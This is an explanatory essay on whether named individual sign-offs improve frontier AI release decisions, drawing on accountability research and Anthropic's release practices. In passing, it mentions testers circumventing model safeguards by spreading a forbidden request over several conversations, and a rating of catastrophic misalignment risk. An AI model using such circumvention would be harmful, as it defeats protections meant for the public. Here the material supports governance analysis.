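# Individual sign-off accountability and the quality of frontier AI release decisions

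## What is an individual sign-off, and what would count as a better release decision?

An individual sign-off is a recorded approval that an identifiable person must give before a decision can go forward. For example, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and doctors sign prescriptions. Some AI developers have adopted the practice for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and some laws require signed statements about those models' risks. The signer may approve the release decision itself, which is the choice to make a model available, publicly or within the company, or to withhold, delay or restrict it. Alternatively, the signer may approve only a judgment that the model's risk is acceptable.

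Supporters of individual sign-off expect people who must answer for a decision to think harder about it, while sceptics expect them to protect themselves. Researchers have studied both effects for decades in other settings, but nobody has measured how having a named signer affects frontier model releases. Any lesson from those settings therefore needs an argument for why it applies to these releases.

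### Where a name can attach

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the assessment before release. Panels of experts tried to plan chemical and biological attacks with the model's help and scored how useful it was. METR, an outside testing group, examined whether the model could speed up AI research. Staff monitored its behaviour in internal use. The company concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, that it could not replace the few specialists able to design a new one, and that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was low. It then released the model with safeguards chosen to match these conclusions.

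Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. Under this policy, staff experts draft a risk report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues look for flaws in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who implements the framework, then approve the report.

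A person can sign off on the evidence, the risk judgment, the release or a later legal statement. Signing off on the evidence means vouching that staff chose the right tests and ran them properly, which takes judgment. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged that the model did not push the frontier, so for biological risk it ran only automated tests and skipped the expert panels. Whoever made that decision determined what evidence every later signer could see.

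The risk judgment goes beyond the evidence, and the gap is growing. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for many of the company's most objective tests. The company had to rely on noisy performance trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model, so a signer in that position cannot decide from measurements alone.

Approving the release is another separate act. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview to be low but still withheld the model from general release, which its safety framework did not require. One person could therefore sign the risk judgment in good conscience while another refused to approve the release. The last kind of sign-off is the attestation, a formal statement, signed by a named person, that something is true or that the company has followed a rule. It may be due weeks after the release,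 in which case it can affect the decision only if the signer knew beforehand that they would have to sign.

### What "responsible" means

Calling a safety officer "responsible" for a release can mean that she has a duty to make sure that the tests are run and an unsafe model is not released (obligation), that she has a duty to explain the decision to someone (accountability), that she deserves blame if things go wrong (blameworthiness), or that she or her employer must pay a fine or damages (liability). *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), an article on the ethics of innovation, distinguishes these four senses and adds a fifth, responsibility as a virtue. It also argues that the purposes for which people assign these kinds of responsibility need not contradict one another.

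Accountability, blame, liability and authority do not always go together in practice. If a signer approves a model on sound evidence and an attack follows that nobody could have foreseen, the signer has a lot to explain but deserves little blame. A company can owe damages even though no individual in it did anything wrong. An officer can be blamed for a launch she had no power to stop.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a system card does not meet this definition by itself, because it informs the public without making anyone answer to a particular body that can question them.

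Psychologists treat accountability as an expectation. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability at work, describes people as accountable when they believe that an audience might evaluate them and that rewards or penalties would follow, even if no evaluation ever takes place. On this view, signing a form does not make someone accountable if they expect nobody to read it, and an engineer who expects to be questioned and face consequences is accountable even without signing anything. This definition is more useful for release decisions because only what the signer expects can affect their judgment at the time.

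### When the signer learns of the duty, and what the reviewers judge

Accountability is pre-decisional when a person learns, before forming a judgment, that they will have to justify it. It is post-decisional when they learn this after forming the judgment or committing to it. The distinction doesn't depend on the date of the review, which nearly always comes after the judgment.

A standing rule at Anthropic illustrates the difference between pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability. Each of the company's risk reports must look back at certain internal deployments made since the previous report, explain how the company decided on them, and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable in light of new information. An officer who approves such a deployment in March knows that the decision will be reviewed in June. Her accountability is pre-decisional because she knows about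 the review when she decides, even though it happens three months later. Now suppose there is no such rule, and users find a way around a released model's safeguards. If the board then asks an officer who has never had to answer to it before to defend the approval, her accountability is post-decisional, since she learns only after the decision that she must justify it.

Under a standing sign-off rule, signers know early that they will have to justify their decision, but they may still settle on a position before the evidence comes in. An officer who tells the launch team on Monday that the model looks fine already has a position to defend when the formal file arrives on Friday. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment on political opinions that included this kind of early commitment. All the participants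 who expected to justify their views knew so from the start, but some wrote down their thoughts only after taking a stand, and the researchers predicted more defensive reasoning from that group.

Accountability systems also differ in whether reviewers judge how the signer decided (process accountability) or what happened afterwards (outcome accountability). About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its framework. This is process accountability, because the review does not consider how things turned out. A board would be using outcome accountability if it cut the signer's bonus whenever a released model figured in a serious attack, however careful the signer had been. Either kind can be pre-decisional or post-decisional. For example, the board could announce its bonus rule before the release or invent it afterwards. Tetlock and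 Mellers (2011) point out in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written with intelligence agencies in mind, that mixtures are also possible.

### Two errors, and why caution is not the same as judgment

A developer can release a model that does serious harm, or withhold one that would have done good. Anthropic faced both risks with Mythos Preview, which it found could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. General release would have given attackers that ability, while withholding the model entirely would have prevented defenders from using it to find the flaws first. The company gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

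Safeguards inside a released model involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Anthropic kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1's safeguards because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity, and it accepts that they will block some harmless requests.

Wrongly releasing a model is a more visible error than wrongly withholding one. An attack makes the news, and investigators can trace it back to an approval. A security flaw that nobody repaired because the model was withheld looks like any other unrepaired flaw.

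Greater caution in releases is the wrong test of whether a sign-off works. Tetlock and Mellers explain why using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. In their example, analysts must decide whether a country is seeking nuclear weapons. The evidence for innocent and guilty countries overlaps because some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones look innocent. Putting pressure on the analysts will not remove this overlap, but they can choose a threshold for how much suspicious evidence it takes to raise the alarm.

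The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose testing gives each model a danger score. Scores for each type of model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for beneficial models and on a higher number for harmful ones. The signer withholds every model that scores above her threshold. With these invented numbers, three signers would get the following results.

| Signer | Centre of harmful models' scores | Threshold | Harmful models released | Beneficial models withheld |
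|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| More cautious, same evidence | 1 | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| Even-handed, better evidence | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

The cautious signer releases about half as many harmful models as the even-handed signer with the same evidence, but withholds half of the beneficial ones. The signer with better evidence releases equally few harmful models and withholds far fewer beneficial ones. Only she can tell the two kinds of model apart more reliably. Tetlock and Mellers write that an accountability system that leaves people's analytical ability and information unchanged can only "change the relative mix of errors". At the extreme, a signer can avoid releasing any harmful models by refusing every release without reading the file.

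If a harmful release is far worse than a lost benefit, the cautious signer in the table may be doing exactly what the public would want, and getting a careless developer to apply a stricter threshold would be a real improvement. But applying a stricter threshold is different from judging the risk more accurately, and requiring a signature might well achieve one without the other.

### Standards for a better decision

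The standards for grading a signer have to be ones that somebody can check without waiting for a long record of errors. Counting errors would be the most direct method, but it is hardly practical because a developer makes few major releases, catastrophes are rare, and nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done. The count would mostly reflect luck.

One is calibration. If a signer gives each of many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten should happen. Nobody can check this for catastrophes, but it can be checked for smaller forecasts that feed into the risk judgment, such as whether outsiders will break a particular safeguard within a month. Tetlock and Mellers note that people tend to be overconfident where they know little, and that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration.

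A good decision also takes contrary evidence into account. The Fable 5.1 release is a modest example. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents came to light in its cybersecurity evaluations. The people making the judgment evidently considered the bad news, but it is harder to tell from the rating alone whether they adjusted enough.

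The threshold for release should reflect how bad each error would be for the public, which may differ a good deal from how bad it would be for the signer.

Finally, the signer should be ready to reverse a decision, both by withdrawing or restricting a model when problems appear and by lifting restrictions that prove unnecessary. For example, Anthropic kept most of Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions in its successor, Fable 5.1, but now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

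### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that having to sign makes people think more carefully. When people don't know their audience's views and haven't yet committed to a position, they try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. A signer doing this would consider what a hostile reviewer might ask, order any missing test, and correct the risk estimate.

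The rival prediction is that signers will protect themselves. A signer who already leans one way may bolster that position, gathering and producing arguments for it instead of re-examining it. A signer may also tell the audience what it wants to hear. Tetlock and colleagues expected people to shift towards the known views of those they must answer to, because this takes the least effort. Or the signer may make a defensive decision, choosing an option she believes is worse for the organisation or the public because it is safer for herself. Such a decision need not look cautious, since approving may be the safer course if she answers to a chief executive who is impatient to launch. If she answers to a regulator after a scandal, delaying is probably safer.

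Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and he warned of a big gap between the laboratory and the world. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the main review of the early research, examines when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Both predictions could therefore hold, in different companies or even for the same signer in different weeks.

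From outside a company, it is difficult to tell a signer who is thinking hard from one who is protecting herself from blame, because both will ask for more tests and memos. A more telling sign of better decisions is whether a recorded objection ever changed a risk estimate, a safeguard or a launch date. Over a longer period, the sign is whether harmful releases become rarer without a matching rise in the number of good models withheld.

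## Does expecting to justify a decision make people judge better?

Expecting to justify a decision can make people judge better if they know about it early enough and will answer to the right kind of audience. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants an accurate judgment, cares more about how people reached it than about a specific outcome, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask for the justification.

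Requiring someone to sign off on a release does not guarantee any of these conditions. The signer could know what her audience wants to hear, or expect it to understand little of her explanation.

### What each condition does

Suppose an officer must decide whether to release a new model and then explain her decision to a panel of outside scientists. If she learns about the panel before she reviews the evidence, she has no position to defend yet and can work through the panel's likely objections before she decides.

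Because she doesn't know the panel's views, she can't satisfy it the easiest way, by agreeing with it. She has to prepare both for a scientist who thinks the model is too dangerous and for one who thinks the safeguards are excessive.

Because the panel wants accuracy, being right is her best preparation. If she expected an audience that mainly wanted reassurance, polishing her slides would help her more than another week of tests. Because the panel is also interested in her process, she focuses on things she can control, such as which tests she relied on and how she dealt with bad results, rather than on whether a criminal group starts using the model in the spring.

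The panel's knowledge matters because people prepare for the questions they expect. Evaluators know that a model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A panel of generalists might never ask about that, so the officer could leave it out with little risk of embarrassment.

The panel's legitimacy affects whether the person signing off tries to give a good answer or to get rid of the questioner. If she suspects the panel of looking for someone to blame, she will probably tell it as little as she can. Tetlock similarly told Government Executive (2017) that people need to believe they will answer to an audience they respect.

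Hall and colleagues treat timing and knowledge of the audience's views as the key conditions. A company can control the timing by adopting a standing rule, but keeping the audience's views unknown is much harder. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people outside the laboratory often answer to managers or voters, whose preferences are usually known. A safety officer generally knows whether her chief executive wants to launch.

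### Known and unknown audiences

The theory behind these conditions starts from Tetlock's assumption, in *Accountability* (1985), that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. In an experiment he published in 1983, people who knew their audience's views moved their stated positions towards those views but did not think in a more complex way. People who did not know those views thought in a more complex way and did not shift their positions.

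The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues gives a better idea of how large these effects are. The researchers asked 325 people for their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers described that other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description.

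Coders then scored each person's written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, for example that capital punishment is barbaric. A 3 meant the writer recognised competing considerations, such as the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person. A 5 meant the writer also explained how those considerations relate to each other.

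Among people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand, those who answered to nobody scored 1.56 on average. Those expecting a liberal partner averaged 1.66, those expecting a conservative partner 1.76, and those who knew nothing about their partner 2.05. The last group scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than each of the others. The gain was modest in absolute terms, since even this group averaged well below 3. The experiment also couldn't show that they reached better conclusions, because there is no agreed correct answer on capital punishment.

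People who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions toward them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people who answered to nobody averaged 4.8. Those expecting to answer to a liberal averaged about 5.5, and those expecting to answer to a conservative averaged about 4.4.

Tetlock and colleagues found that this shift occurred only when people had time to think before stating their opinion, and that it shrank when the analysis took account of the thoughts people had written down. They had expected a lazy, almost automatic reflex, but concluded that participants were making a real effort to see the issue as their partner would. An officer who knows that her chief executive is impatient may do the same. She might spend a week imagining his arguments, come to find them persuasive, and sign sincerely. Asking her afterwards whether she felt pressured would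 not reveal his influence.

### Accuracy and confidence

Forecasting tasks have right answers, which makes them a better test of judgment. In an experiment that Tetlock and Kim published in 1987, participants predicted how other people had responded to a personality test and stated how confident they were. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that participants who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and that their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. The greater complexity of their thinking accounted statistically for both improvements.

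Tetlock and colleagues note that accountability reduces overconfidence, while making a judgment task more important has been found to worsen it. Reminding an officer that millions of people will use the model may therefore be a poor substitute for telling her that somebody will question her about her decision.

The evidence that accountability improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it improves calibration. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, Ruscio (2000) gave 112 people a task modelled on the predictions clinicians make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some versions of the task, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. Accuracy was associated with need for cognition, a person's inclination to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Ruscio therefore emphasised redesigning the task and selecting and training the forecasters.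 A company that followed this advice would focus more on choosing the right signer than on the details of the sign-off.

Better calibration would still be useful in a release decision. Suppose a signer is 95 per cent sure that a safeguard will hold for the first month after release, and expecting to be questioned lowers her confidence to 80 per cent. She may know no more about the safeguard, but the company now has more reason to prepare for its failure.

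### Catching a machine's errors

Some of the evidence in a release file may come from AI. A developer could have one model review ten thousand test conversations with another model and flag the worrying ones. The signer would then see a summary of the flags, and her judgment would depend on whether anyone noticed the reviewing model's mistakes.

People often rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for information themselves, a tendency called automation bias. It leads them to miss problems the aid did not report (errors of omission) and to follow the aid's advice against better evidence (errors of commission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses it as a continuing problem for people who work with AI decision-support systems.

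In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. The study put 80 students on a simplified flight simulator and gave half of them an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes erred and that their other instruments never did. The aid failed to announce an event on six occasions out of a hundred. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, while students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 0.18.

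On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. A developer that kept AI out of the evidence altogether could therefore make more errors than it avoided.

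Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in a study published in 2000. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins reviewed the literature in 2019 and found only one other published study of accountability in people working with automation, with results in the same direction.

The result held only partly for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

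Pilots answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to the accountability they already felt. It is also possible that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Under either explanation, a signature rule would help least with a conscientious safety officer and might help more with a colleague who had never thought of the release as her responsibility.

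The students in the simulator also had an advantage over a signer, because they could catch every error by glancing at a gauge they knew to be correct. A signer who doubts an AI summary of ten thousand conversations has no such gauge, and reading all the conversations would take months. Accountability is more likely to help if she can check the summary quickly, such as by reading a random sample of the conversations the AI did not flag with help from a specialist.

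### When more effort doesn't help

These results fit a general pattern that Lerner and Tetlock found in the research. Accountability reduces biases that come from paying too little attention to the evidence or to one's own reasoning. It has no effect on biases that people lack the knowledge or training to avoid. It makes biases worse when the extra effort leads people to use irrelevant information or to choose whatever is easiest to justify.

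Expecting to justify a decision is most likely to improve judgment when the problem is lack of effort. Suppose that, according to the summary of a release file, the model's safeguards held, but an appendix describes two testers who got past them by spreading a forbidden request over several conversations. A busy signer might read only the summary and approve the release, while one who expects questions would read the appendix, notice the contradiction and ask whether anyone has fixed the weakness. Expecting questions gives her a reason to keep reading, and she needs no special skill to spot the problem. The experiments in which accountability worked have a similar structure. Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which it made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously, and Tetlock found in another 1983 experiment that it stopped first impressions from dominating a legal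 judgment.

Greater care may not make up for missing knowledge. Suppose testers check whether a model can find flaws in software by giving it a short instruction, no means of running code and one attempt at each of 50 tasks. It solves four, but with proper tools and ten attempts at each it would have solved 30. The signer's report gives only the score of four out of 50. Fear of being questioned may lead her to read the report twice, check the arithmetic and compare the score with the previous model's. These checks will make her more confident in a score that understates what the model can do.

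Laboratory experiments may understate what accountability can do in such a case, because participants usually have to work with the material they are given, while a signer can call in an expert. If she expects a panel that knows about failures of this kind, she might ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and pay an outside team to try harder. But she can't think of asking unless somebody knows that a test can miss those abilities, which is a good reason for wanting a well-informed audience.

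### When more effort does harm

Tetlock and Boettger showed how diligence can make judgments worse. They asked students to predict the grade average of a student, Robert, at a university where the average was about 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts irrelevant to grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that his longest relationship had lasted two months. A third group received further evidence that supported the same prediction as his study hours, and a fourth received evidence that supported the opposite prediction. Half of each group expected the researchers to interview them about how they had used the information.

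The numbers below show how far the average prediction lay from 3.0. A larger number means that the students drew a stronger conclusion.

| What the students knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contrary evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

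Irrelevant facts weakened everyone's predictions, a pattern psychologists call the dilution effect. Predictions weakened by a little under half among students who answered to nobody, and by more than four fifths among accountable students. The written notes suggest this was because accountable students worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One decided that a man who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and so a poor student, while another took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, in which students judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

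Tetlock and Boettger partly anticipated the objection that the students reasonably assumed researchers wouldn't give them useless facts. They told participants that they might not find the information useful, and they used only facts that at least 80 per cent of a separate group of students had rated as worthless for the prediction.

The table also counts against a simpler explanation, that accountable people just choose safe answers near the middle of the scale. Accountable students' predictions were no more moderate than the other students' when they knew only Robert's study hours, and were more extreme when additional evidence supported a more extreme prediction. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made people use more information without making them better at telling which information was useful.

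Release files are long, and much of their content has little bearing on catastrophic risk. Suppose a file reports a trial in which beginners completed a dangerous laboratory procedure far more often with the model's help than without it. The file also reports that the model is courteous, translates well and rarely flatters its users. A conscientious signer who tries to consider every page might decide that such a well-behaved model is probably careful with laboratory procedures too, and give too little weight to the one result that matters. Irrelevant worries can likewise dilute a well-founded finding that a model is safe.

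Looking for a defensible choice causes a different kind of error. In a 1989 study of consumers' brand choices, Simonson found that a product tended to gain buyers when a change in the alternatives made it the middle option. This compromise effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. A middle option is easy to justify because the person choosing it can claim to have avoided both extremes.

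Suppose a signer must choose between standard and strict safeguards for a model. Standard safeguards become the compromise if the launch team adds a proposal to release with none, while strict safeguards become the compromise if the safety team adds a proposal to withhold the model. The model is equally dangerous in both cases. The middle option may be right, but a signer who wants a choice she can defend gives much influence to whoever draws up the list of options.

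Tetlock and Mellers list related failures. In some experiments, accountable people were more easily misled by plausible but wrong reasoning, and in others they avoided options with unknown odds. This avoidance could matter a good deal for frontier models, where the odds of the worst outcomes are nearly always unknown.

### From the laboratory to working professionals

In a 2019 systematic review, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen searched five databases for work up to 2016 and found 211 studies containing 266 experiments on accountability. At least a dozen of the studies concern auditing, and others deal with labour arbitration, police responses to riots and young footballers.

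The findings that matter most for sign-offs rest on a narrower body of research. Hall and colleagues cite a 1998 search of the management and psychology literature that found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Tetlock took part in most of the experiments that established the value of an audience whose views are unknown, so a mixed result from an outsider such as Ruscio carries more weight. The later work that Hall and colleagues reviewed, including 57 empirical articles on organisations, also gave mixed results.

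Many of the classic experiments used students who had little to lose. Tetlock and Boettger's participants received course credit or four dollars, and those held accountable expected only a recorded interview. Someone who signs off on an AI release could lose her job or reputation. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about how people respond when they expect to explain themselves, but much less about how they respond when they expect punishment, which could make them more careful or more fearful.

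The studies were also short. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and a signer may approve models for years. By her tenth approval, she will have a fair idea of what her reviewers ask and which answers satisfy them, so she will no longer be justifying her decisions to people whose views she doesn't know.

Working professionals don't always respond as students do. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, recruited staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about new ads. Each participant gave a private opinion of 12 ads, saw research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether participants expected to answer for their predictions.

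When they were accountable, research staff and account staff (who look after clients) gave the data more weight, and creative staff gave it less. Brown's explanation is that each group was guided by the people it normally answers to. Supervisors in research and account departments favour numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments favour empathy and personal judgment. The managers were bolstering a way of deciding that their own department would approve of.

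Accountability also made the agency staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made Tetlock and Boettger's students slightly less confident. But the staff did better than the students in one respect. When the research was uninformative, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment, so they could apparently tell good data from bad. They were working in their own trade, and had probably learned to do this from experience rather than from being held accountable.

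Brown's study is more relevant to release decisions than an experiment on Robert's grades, because it involved experienced people, a commercial choice and colleagues with different loyalties. Suppose a developer requires both its head of security and its head of product to approve a model. The head of security might rely on the attacks her team carried out, since her peers respect those, and the head of product on months of trouble-free use by early customers. Brown warns that accountability can make it harder for such a mixed group to agree. Each could become more confident in a different answer, and their confidence would not help the company decide who was right.

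## What changes when people must answer for a choice they have already made?

People who must answer for a choice they have already made tend to defend it, and expecting questions can make them defend it harder. In Tetlock's 1983 study of first impressions, accountability had no benefit once people had formed an opinion, even if they had not shared it.

### Learning too late

Tetlock asked people to judge a defendant's guilt from the evidence in a simulated murder case. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others read the defence evidence first. He told one group before they read anything that they would have to justify their judgment, told a second group only after they had finished reading, and did not ask a third group to justify theirs.

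People who answered to nobody gave too much weight to whatever they read first, so they judged the same facts differently depending on the order. Accountability corrected this but, according to Tetlock's 1985 essay, only for people who knew about it before they saw the evidence.

Both accountable groups expected to explain themselves by the time they gave their judgment. The only difference was that one group had known this while reading. If accountability worked by making people more careful when they state a conclusion, it would have helped both groups. It must therefore affect people earlier, while they are taking in the evidence.

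A developer might pick its signer on the last day of testing. By then she has followed the tests for a month as an interested colleague, and the early results were good. She has told nobody what she thinks, and she may read the final file very carefully, but she read the early results without asking how a critic would interpret them.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same contrast when people predicted a stranger's answers to a personality test. Accuracy and calibration improved only among participants who were told, before seeing a sample of the stranger's answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. Those told after seeing the sample could still have tried harder on their predictions, but they had already formed an impression of the person.

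### Taking a stand

Early notice isn't enough if the signer commits herself before she has thought. In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, all the accountable participants had early notice. Among participants who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts, those who answered to nobody scored 1.64 for complexity of thought. Those expecting a partner of unknown views scored 1.39, those expecting a conservative 1.47 and those expecting a liberal 1.32. Expecting a partner of unknown views had helped people who had not yet taken a stand, but it left those who had taken one thinking more simply than people who answered to nobody.

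People's thinking narrowed only when they had both taken a position and expected to defend it. Those who answered to nobody wrote thoughts of about the same complexity whether they rated the policies first or last.

The differences are small, at most a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and simpler thoughts are not always worse. Someone preparing for a debate will naturally write down the arguments for her own side. But that is the wrong approach for a signer whose task is to check a model.

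Tetlock and colleagues explain these results with a theory in which people cope with accountability in three ways, depending on their situation.

| The signer's situation | Likely response | What it could look like before a release |
|---|---|---|
| She knows what her audience wants and has not committed herself | She moves towards the audience's view | She comes to share the chief executive's optimism about the safeguards |
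| She does not know what her audience wants and has not committed herself | She criticises her own reasoning | She asks for the test that a sceptic would ask for |
| She has committed herself | She bolsters her position | She collects reasons why a bad test result doesn't matter |

According to the theory, people bolster a stand they have already taken because criticising it, or adopting their audience's view, may make them seem to lack the courage of their convictions. People can also combine these responses. An officer might guess what an unfamiliar panel thinks, lean that way, and still work through the objections.

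Agreement with an audience can be shallow. Tetlock told Government Executive about "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt an audience's view and snap back when the audience disappears. A signer who approved a model because an impatient executive was in the room might change her mind once he leaves the company. But if she has persuaded herself by bolstering her approval, his departure would probably make no difference.

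The researchers also had the accountable participants in the 1989 experiment sign their names, to strengthen their sense of personal accountability. Because these participants also expected a recorded conversation, the signature's separate effect is unknown. They reported feeling more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also having more fun.

Socially anxious people reacted more strongly in two of the groups. They thought in more complex ways when they had not yet taken a stand and faced an unknown audience, and in simpler, more one-sided ways when they had taken a stand and faced a conservative. Each group had only about 40 people, and most of the study's other predictions about personality failed, so this is weak evidence at best. Still, the employee who worries most about criticism might be an excellent signer in the first week of testing but a poor one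 after the launch.

### Clinging to a failing choice

Bolstering becomes more harmful when people can put more resources behind a bad decision. Doing so is called escalation of commitment. In a classic 1976 experiment, Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company that was giving extra research money to one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that a previous executive had chosen it. All the students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

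Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Students who had inherited the choice saw the same poor figures but gave a good deal less, which suggests that many of those who had made the choice were trying to prove themselves right, and not just making a sensible decision to fund a division that needed the money.

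Fox and Staw (1979) had students play administrators whose policy was failing, and varied how secure the administrator's job was and how strongly the board of directors resisted the policy. Administrators with insecure jobs and a sceptical board stuck to the policy most. For an administrator who might lose her job, changing course would have confirmed the board's doubts about her, so the board's scepticism gave her a reason to persist rather than reconsider.

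A developer could easily create these conditions by accident. After a release goes wrong, an angry board may tell the safety officer that her job is at risk and summon her to explain the approval. If the model is still available and evidence is still coming in, the board needs her honest opinion on whether to withdraw the model, but its actions have made it riskier for her to give one.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a later study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes contributed to escalation but were not necessary for it. Escalation researchers had previously proposed that people escalate only when they made the first choice, were responsible for the outcome and saw it go badly. Meta-analysis has also confirmed the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because of what they have already put into it, though its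 strength depends on the type of decision. Having a new person sign off, instead of someone committed to an earlier decision, should therefore reduce that decision's influence without removing it.

Tetlock and Mellers, drawing partly on a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw, warn that people held accountable for outcomes they can't control may keep defending a bad forecast when they can't back away from it. Forecasters in that position insist that they were right and only the timing was off.

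### Where a developer becomes committed

No experiment has followed a signer through a model release, and experiments in which students divide imaginary money differ greatly from that setting. But a release has several identifiable points at which someone becomes committed, and the experiments suggest different dangers at each.

Suppose an officer learns in January, before testing starts, that she will have to approve a model and explain her decision to outside scientists. In February a tester gets past one of the safeguards. Nobody has promised a launch date yet, so asking for another month of work leads only to an awkward meeting. In April the chief executive tells customers that the model will launch on 15 May. If the tester instead gets past the safeguard on 10 May, the result is just as informative, but acting on it means breaking a promise to customers.

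The announcement commits the company but does not by itself commit the officer. If she has kept her opinion to herself, the main danger is that she will reason towards what she now knows the chief executive wants. If she told him in March that the date looked safe, bolstering is the greater danger, because she has a position of her own to protect. Keeping her out of the conversation about dates would only partly solve this, because she can still read the announcement.

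An earlier approval can make it harder for her to refuse a new model, even one with no launch date. Suppose she approved last year's model partly because of a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions. The new model uses the same filter, and testers find a way around it that also works on the old one. Refusing the new model would mean admitting that the old one, which millions of people are using, has the same weakness. She may start to play down the problem by focusing on how much skill the attack requires. A colleague who never approved the old model could report the weakness without hurting his reputation, much like Staw's students who inherited someone else's choice. He would also know less about the filter, so the company would lose some expertise in exchange for a fresher view.

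Having to publish a risk report affects its author in opposite ways before and after it comes out. While she is drafting it, knowing that hostile experts will read it gives her a reason to look for its weak points. Once it is published, those experts are attacking a document with her name on it, and an objection that would have improved the draft can feel like an accusation.

A company can still revise a judgment after publishing it, as Anthropic did when it changed its misalignment rating. Regularly scheduled reports help because each one gives its signers a routine occasion to change a judgment, whereas an unscheduled correction draws attention to the mistake.

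Withdrawing a live model takes something away from customers and costs the company money. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong reports a role-playing exercise in which groups had to decide what to do about a dangerous drug their company was already selling. None of the 57 groups in the standard version agreed to take it off the market, and 79 per cent took steps to prevent its removal. Of the people who answered a questionnaire about that decision, 97 per cent called it irresponsible.

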